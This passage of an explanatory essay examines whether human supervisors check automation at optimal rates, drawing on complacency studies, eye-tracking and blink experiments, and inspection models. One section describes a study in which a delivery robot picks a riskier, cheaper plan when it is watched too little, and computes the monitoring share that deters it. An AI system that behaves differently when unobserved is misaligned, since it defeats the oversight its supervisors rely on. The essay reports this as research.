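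Such an operator is complacent by Moray's definition, since they should still check the better automation every 8.3 seconds. But the cause is the missing feedback. If the display showed each miss, the operator would know the true failure rate and would have no reason to stop checking.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) observed how missing feedback affected trust. They asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of people identified the overlooked target, while 67 per cent identified the false alarm. Trust in the automation fell among people who detected the errors and rose among those who did not.

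This makes it hard to tell whether trust causes people to miss failures. In the replication, people who trusted the automation more also left longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and detected fewer failures (−0.39). Trust may have made them look less, but people who looked less would also have seen fewer failures and so had more reason to trust the automation. Average trust did not differ significantly between the four groups, but this is weak evidence that it was the same, because with only six people in each group the test had about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

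The people with highly reliable automation did not complete the spiral, since their gaps stopped growing after the third block. They also had the least confidence in their own monitoring, though the difference only approached significance. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that these people knew the automation was imperfect, saw few failures and suspected that they were missing some. That inference would be sound, and an operator who expects to miss some failures can correct for them. The spiral in the calculation assumes that the operator never makes this correction.

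Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied monitoring for a single failure. This is closer to working life, where automation may run for months without trouble, but it makes complacency harder to prove. Until the failure occurs, each person has seen the automation work without fault, which can be a good reason to check less often. Each person also has only one failure to catch or miss. If the only failure in half an hour lasts ten seconds, a person needs about 180 looks to be certain of catching it. Someone who thinks avoiding a miss is worth only 150 looks is right to ignore the display, and will usually miss the failure. Such an experiment can show how many people miss a rare failure, but we can't judge whether they should have caught it without deciding how many looks avoiding a miss is worth.

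### Looking without noticing

All the calculations so far assume that a person who looks at an abnormal gauge notices that it is abnormal. Duley and colleagues (1997) found that people could look at the display and still miss failures. They superimposed the gauges on the steering display, so people had the gauges in view while keeping the aircraft in its rectangle. If people missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere, this should have eliminated the misses.

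The replication contains a hint of the same thing. By the eighth block, people with highly reliable automation were looking at the gauges about as efficiently as the other groups, but they still detected significantly fewer failures. If every look reveals any failure that is present, the share of failures caught with a given pattern of looks does not depend on how many failures there are, so something else must explain the remaining difference, if it is real.

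One possibility is that the average gap between looks conceals their timing. If a failure begins at a random moment in a gap of length g, the next look comes in time with probability w/g, or with certainty if g is shorter than w. Over a whole session, the expected share of failures caught is therefore

Σ min(g, w)/Σ g

where both sums run over all the gaps. A person who looks every ten seconds catches every ten-second failure. One whose gaps alternate between 4 and 16 seconds has the same average, but catches only (4 + 10)/(4 + 16), or 70 per cent.

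Anyone with a full eye-tracking record can calculate this figure for each participant and compare it with the number of failures the participant caught. If the participant caught about as many as the formula predicts, they missed the others because they weren't looking. If they caught far fewer, they must have looked at some failures without noticing them, or noticed them and responded too late.

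Bagheri and Jamieson report a cruder comparison, a correlation of −0.57 between the average gap and the detection rate. Differences in the average gap therefore account for about a third of the variation in detection. Inattentive looks need not explain the rest, because chance alone adds a lot of variation. In a block with two failures, a person who catches 70 per cent in the long run can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. This chance variation would keep the correlation well short of −1 even if every look were perfect.

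Eye trackers also have limits. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman write that airline pilots' trainers have turned to eye tracking as a main way of evaluating monitoring. They consider it useful but argue against relying on it alone. An eye tracker can show that a pilot looked at an instrument, but not whether the pilot was thinking about it. How long people look may also matter. In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, people who detected the errors spent longer looking at the central feed and moved their eyes to it significantly more often than those who did not.

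If looks can fail, the automation's reliability affects the best rate of looking even when the looks are regular. Suppose that each look has an independent one-in-five chance of missing an abnormal gauge, and that a missed failure again counts as much as 100 looks. Looking every ten seconds catches 80 per cent of failures. Looking every five seconds gives a second chance at each failure and catches 96 per cent, but takes 60 more looks per block. The extra looks are worthwhile with the worse automation, where they catch about 1.1 more failures per block, but not with the better automation, where they catch about one more in every three blocks. The optimal operator therefore looks half as often at the better automation and detects 80 per cent of its failures, compared with 96 per cent for the worse automation.

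Repeating any fallible check helps only if the second look has a new chance of catching what the first missed. If someone overlooks an abnormal pointer because they expect a normal one, a clearer display or a task that makes them read out each gauge would probably help more than extra looks.

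## Do people check at the times these models prescribe?

A careless person and someone who checks a very reliable system optimally can leave equally long gaps between checks. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the problem and see whether the gaps change as the models predict. Four predictions are specific enough for this test.

### Four predictions and what would test them

With a constant hazard rate, the best interval is proportional to 1/√(λk), where λ is the failure rate and k is the harm from an undetected failure. If failures become four times as frequent or four times as harmful, the interval should halve. When failures become four times as frequent, a person who ignores the failure rate would keep the old interval, and one who checks in proportion to it would cut the interval to a quarter. To tell these responses apart, the experimenter needs failures that last until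 someone finds them, known values of λ, k and the burden of a check, c, and the time of every check. The experimenter can learn little from the average interval alone, because someone who finds a check four times as burdensome as intended will double every interval but will still halve the intervals when λ quadruples.

The failure rates also need to differ widely. If one is four times the other, a person who uses a single interval midway between the two best ones loses only about 6 per cent more than the minimum, and so has little reason to adjust. With a sixteenfold difference, the loss is 25 per cent above the minimum.

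As a system ages and its hazard rate rises, the intervals between checks should get shorter. To test whether a person is responding to the system's age, the experimenter has to record that age at each check and should replace the system with a new one partway through the session. An optimal checker's intervals will then return to their original length. The replacement will make no difference if the person was checking more often only because of practice or growing boredom with the other tasks.

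A clue should trigger a check only when it raises the belief in a failure past a fixed threshold, and then the check should be immediate. The same noise should therefore prompt a check late in an interval, but not right after a check that found the system working. A nervous person might check after every noise. To test whether people follow this rule, an experimenter needs a record of all the clues, including those the person ignored, and must know how much more likely a failed system was than a working one to produce each clue.

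When a person monitors several systems, the models prescribe checking them in order of Whittle index rather than current expected loss. Testing whether people do this requires systems on which the two rules disagree, and a record of how long each system had gone unchecked at the time of each choice. The earlier example of ten pumps, one far more dangerous than the rest, would be suitable because the index rule gives that pump about half of the checks, while the myopic rule, which uses current expected loss, gives it nearly all of them.

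### Catching events of unknown length

Some of the most precise comparisons between human checking and a computed optimum concern eye movements. Hoppe and Rothkopf studied how people learn when to look (*Learning rational temporal eye movement strategies*, 2016). Hoppe's thesis, *Eye movements in dynamic environments* (2019), describes the experiment in detail. Participants watched two small circles too far apart on a screen to see at once. In each trial, the dot inside one circle vanished briefly, and the participant had to press a button to indicate which side it was on.

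The dot stayed away for about 0.15, 0.75 or 1.5 seconds, depending on the side and the block of trials. Nobody told the participants which durations applied, so they had to learn them over the 20 trials of a block. Ten students each completed 30 blocks, and the analysis covers eight of the students.

An event's duration is its exposure window, w. A person misses the event only if it begins and ends while they are looking at the other circle. If events last 1.5 seconds on the left and 0.15 seconds on the right, a person can watch the right for about a second at a time and miss almost no events on the left.

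Participants adjusted in this direction. At the start of a block they divided their time evenly, but within five to ten trials they were looking longer at the side with the shorter events. The difference in looking time grew with the difference in duration (r² = 0.93 across the six combinations of durations). Participants also switched sides faster when events were short overall.

This is good evidence that people can learn how long it is safe to look away. But every trial contained one event, and all events counted equally, so the experiment varied neither the failure rate nor the loss and did not test the square-root prediction.

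It also differed from the flight simulation in that participants who saw no event in a trial knew they had missed one. They therefore could not mistake a missed failure for a good record, which may partly explain why they learned so quickly.

Detection improved over a block when events were short and hard to catch, but became slightly worse when they were long and easy. If participants had cared only about catching events, they would have had no reason to check so much less often in the easy blocks.

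### Danger that rises and falls

A blink briefly interrupts checking. In *Humans quickly learn to blink strategically in response to environmental task demands*, Hoppe, Helfmann and Rothkopf (2018) studied when people blink. In the version in Hoppe's thesis, 25 people followed a dot around a circle and pressed a button whenever it turned into a face for 50 milliseconds, so briefly that a single blink could hide it. Most of the faces appeared around one part of the circle, which participants had to discover.

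Participants blinked about 11 times a minute in the dangerous part and 20 times a minute elsewhere. The rate was 16 just before the dangerous part and 25 just after it, as if they had postponed blinks until it was over. On average, the pattern settled after about 13 laps. Participants did not know that the experimenters were interested in blinking, so they are unlikely to have changed how they blinked to please them.

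People blinked less when the hazard rate was higher, much as the models prescribe more frequent checks on an ageing system. However, the hazard rose and fell every few seconds, and the model that Hoppe and colleagues fitted contains no square root. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of checking more often in dangerous periods, but not the exact square-root rule. Hoppe and colleagues also conclude that better performers blinked more strategically, not less often, but the evidence for this is thin. Detection had a correlation of 0.51 with the estimated weight that a person put on the task and 0.38 with blinking less, and 25 people are too few to show that these correlations differ.

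Another experiment in the thesis is closer to the problem of one checker monitoring several systems. Participants monitored three circles, each containing a dot that moved at random three times a second. They could see a dot only while looking at its circle. The trial ended when any dot left its circle, and the participant succeeded if they were looking at that circle at the time. One participant succeeded in 73 per cent of trials and another in 53 per cent. Choosing a circle at random would succeed in a third.

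The dots keep moving when unwatched, so the task is a small restless bandit with hidden states. But the thesis's "optimal" policy, looking at the dot most likely to leave its circle in the next step, is myopic. It doesn't account for what a look now would reveal about where to look later, so a good match between this policy and human gaze can't show whether people follow an index.

The same experiment includes a case where a miss is weak evidence about the person. Participants saw eight sets of movements, 15 times each in disguised form, and did worse on one set. Three steps before the end of that set, the dot that left was not the one most likely to leave, so someone who looked in the best place would often have failed.

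People can sometimes plan more than one eye movement ahead. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, describe a search for a target hidden in an irregular shape, in which participants could move their eyes either once or twice. When two movements are available, the best first landing point may reveal less but leave more for the second to reveal. A model that planned both movements together was better at predicting where people looked than one that chose the best next look each time. The shape didn't change during the search, though, so participants didn't have to weigh how quickly their information would go out of date. In other experiments with such tasks, observers earned less than they could have because they looked in the wrong places.

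Psychologists also use the name "restless bandit" for gambling games in which the payoffs of several options drift up and down. These games are a poor substitute for tasks with hidden failures. A player who finds a good option has reason to return to it, because each choice collects that option's current payoff, whereas an inspector who finds a pump in good order has reason to leave it alone for a while.

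### An hour with a robot

In *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), thirty-two engineering students imagined supervising a delivery robot for an hour. They could spend any part of the hour grading exam papers for pay instead. The robot had a safe plan and a cheaper, riskier one, and would choose between them based on how much of the hour the student spent watching.

In the paper's units, the robot's cost is 17.80 for the safe plan. For the risky plan, it is 13.54 if nobody is watching and 26.54 if a supervisor sees it and stops it. Choosing the risky plan therefore lowers the robot's cost by 4.26 if nobody is watching and raises it by 8.74 if the supervisor stops it. The safe plan is better for the robot when the supervisor watches for more than 4.26/(4.26 + 8.74), or about 0.33, of the time. A student's best strategy was to monitor for just under 20 minutes and grade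 for the rest of the hour.

In the first of five trials, five students came close to this optimum, 18 monitored for longer (sceptics, in Moray's terms) and nine for less (complacent supervisors). As they saw their results, most moved towards the optimum, and by the last two trials very few spent less than a quarter of the hour monitoring.

It may be unfair to call the 18 students sceptical, because those unsure of the calculation had good reason to allow a margin. Monitoring for five minutes too long cost a student only five minutes' pay for grading, but monitoring for slightly too little time let the robot choose the risky plan. Fifteen students with high average earnings kept adjusting their monitoring time, sometimes went below the limit and took large losses. Sheridan and Rouse's subjects were similarly reluctant to leave long intervals between checks.

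The robot experiment has a definite optimum and stated payoffs, but it does not test the inspection models. The best monitoring time depends on the robot's temptation to cheat, not on a failure rate, whereas a pump's failures do not depend on whether anyone is watching. The students also chose how many minutes to monitor in total, not when to check, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the students risked no real money or reputation.

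### Counting checks without an optimum

Other researchers have measured how much people check without calculating how much checking was necessary. In *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, Cain (2016) asked 101 psychology students to supervise a simulated system for detecting intruders on a computer network. Cain varied the system's reliability and counted how often the students clicked through to the log files, treating fewer clicks as more complacency. Reliability predicted both trust and complacency, but the data did not support the idea that reliability affected complacency through trust.

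Clicks measure checking directly, but an optimal checker would also click less with a more reliable system. One would need to know how much is lost with each click and each undetected intrusion to call the drop in clicks complacency.

Research on people who supervise robots has a similar gap. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) assumes that people monitor a robot less as they trust it more. In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring* (2022), Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues used data they collected from people supervising a robot worker online to estimate the probability of monitoring at each level of trust. Such a model can help a designer anticipate what supervisors will do, but not judge whether they monitor enough, because that depends on how trustworthy the robot is.

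Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, endorse the definition of complacency as monitoring below a normative rate. They asked 475 people how often they would monitor automation in imaginary situations, and treated lower answers as more complacent. Attitudes to monitoring, measured with a new scale, predicted these answers fairly well (the scale's correlation with hypothetical complacency was −0.42). But they did not compare the answers with a normative rate, so some of the "complacent" answers may have been sensible.

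The same question now arises when people get answers from artificial intelligence. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey on the hidden work of making AI usable, classed respondents as verifiers if they said they compared AI answers with any outside source. People who reported more kinds of difficulty with AI tools also reported more verification. The survey relies on self-reports and sets no standard for how much people should check.

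Theory can supply a standard. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a reader can ignore a result, trust it or pay to verify it. Let ρ be the probability that the result is right, V the value of using a correct result, D the damage from relying on a wrong one, and c the cost of verification. Verifying is best when

c/V ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − c/D

Suppose that verification takes ten minutes, a correct result saves 100 minutes, and a wrong one wastes 200. The reader should verify if the probability that the result is right is between 10 and 95 per cent. Below that range, verifying takes longer than the time it can be expected to save, and above it, the expected loss from accepting the result unchecked is less than ten minutes. When an AI system's accuracy rises from 94 to 96 per cent, the optimal reader therefore stops verifying. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly concludes that small changes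 in the ability of a worker or the AI can cause abrupt switches between doing a task, delegating it with verification and delegating it without.

Neither of these theoretical papers tests its predictions on people, and the survey has no optimum to compare its responses with. A direct test would be simple. Participants would receive answers with a known error rate, pay a stated price for each one they verify, and lose a stated amount for each error they let through. An experimenter could move the error rate across both thresholds and see whether people stop verifying where they should.

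### Can private costs excuse any behaviour?

In all these comparisons, the optimum depends on how burdensome the experimenter assumes a check is. Participants may also be doing the best they can given an imprecise sense of time, limited memory and the effort of moving their eyes. Behaviour that is optimal within such limits is called bounded-optimal or resource-rational.

Hoppe and Rothkopf used this idea to explain why participants became worse at catching long events. They began with an ideal observer who cares only about detection, then added errors in judging time that grow with the interval, variation in how long people look, a minimum time to take in what they see, and a cost for each switch. When events are long, an extra switch improves detection too little to be worth the effort. Rothkopf and Hayhoe report that people would give up about a 1.55 per cent chance of detection to avoid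 one gaze shift, which makes missing an event as bad as making about 65 gaze shifts.

A single interval cannot test this explanation, because a researcher can choose the cost of a check after seeing the behaviour. A person who checks the pump in the 20-hour example every 40 hours is checking optimally if their actual cost per check is 4.

A second condition can test the model. If the loss rate rises from 5 to 20, the same person should check every 20 hours. Suppose they check every 30 hours instead. That interval is optimal only if a check costs 9, so no single cost makes both the old and new intervals optimal. A researcher who lets the cost change between conditions can fit both intervals, but can't predict either one in advance.

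Hoppe and Rothkopf's model passes this test better than the objection suggests. They used one set of costs for all six combinations of event durations. They fitted the model to the later trials of each block, and it then reproduced how people learned in the earlier trials without new parameters. The best fit has a squared error of 0.15, which rises to 0.65 without the switching cost. Even a separate average for each of the nine looking times would leave an error of 0.09.

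Still, the evidence is weaker than the thesis's statistics imply. The full model has six fitted parameters for those nine looking times, though some of the six describe the variation between looks. The thesis reports that the full model is 10,000 times more probable than the next best, but this calculation treats 90 averages from the same eight people as independent. To simulate learning, Hoppe and Rothkopf worked out what participants would have seen from the participants' own average pattern of looks. The rival models are all versions of the full model with one part missing, so none represents a simple rule of thumb. The form of the switching cost was also unknown, so the researchers had to choose one.

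The three limits also do not excuse the same behaviour. Suppose that a checker aims for regular intervals but varies around the average m, with a standard deviation of v times m. For failures that last until a check finds them, the cost per hour is about

c/m + λkm(1 + v²)/2

Long gaps do more harm than short gaps save, so the best average interval is √(2c/(λk)) divided by √(1 + v²). With v = 0.2, the 20-hour interval shrinks to 19.6 hours and the cost rises by 2 per cent. A person with no memory of the last check can do no better than check at random moments. In that case v = 1, the best average interval is 14 hours, and the cost rises by 41 per cent. Poor timing and poor memory are therefore reasons to check such a system more often. Of the three limits, only the effort of switching can justify longer intervals. (Brief failures are different. If a miss is barely worth preventing, irregular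 looks may catch too few of them to justify looking often.)

The dispute then depends on how large the switching cost is, which researchers can measure separately. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest moving the two circles further apart, or giving participants a second mental task, and seeing how the estimated cost changes. *Improving saliency models' predictions of the next fixation with humans' intrinsic cost of gaze shifts* (Kadner, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) uses an empirical measurement of this cost to predict where people looking at pictures will look next. In an equivalent test for the pump, the experimenter would first find out how much a person must be paid to make one extra check, then use that amount to predict the person's checking intervals at several failure rates before observing any of them.
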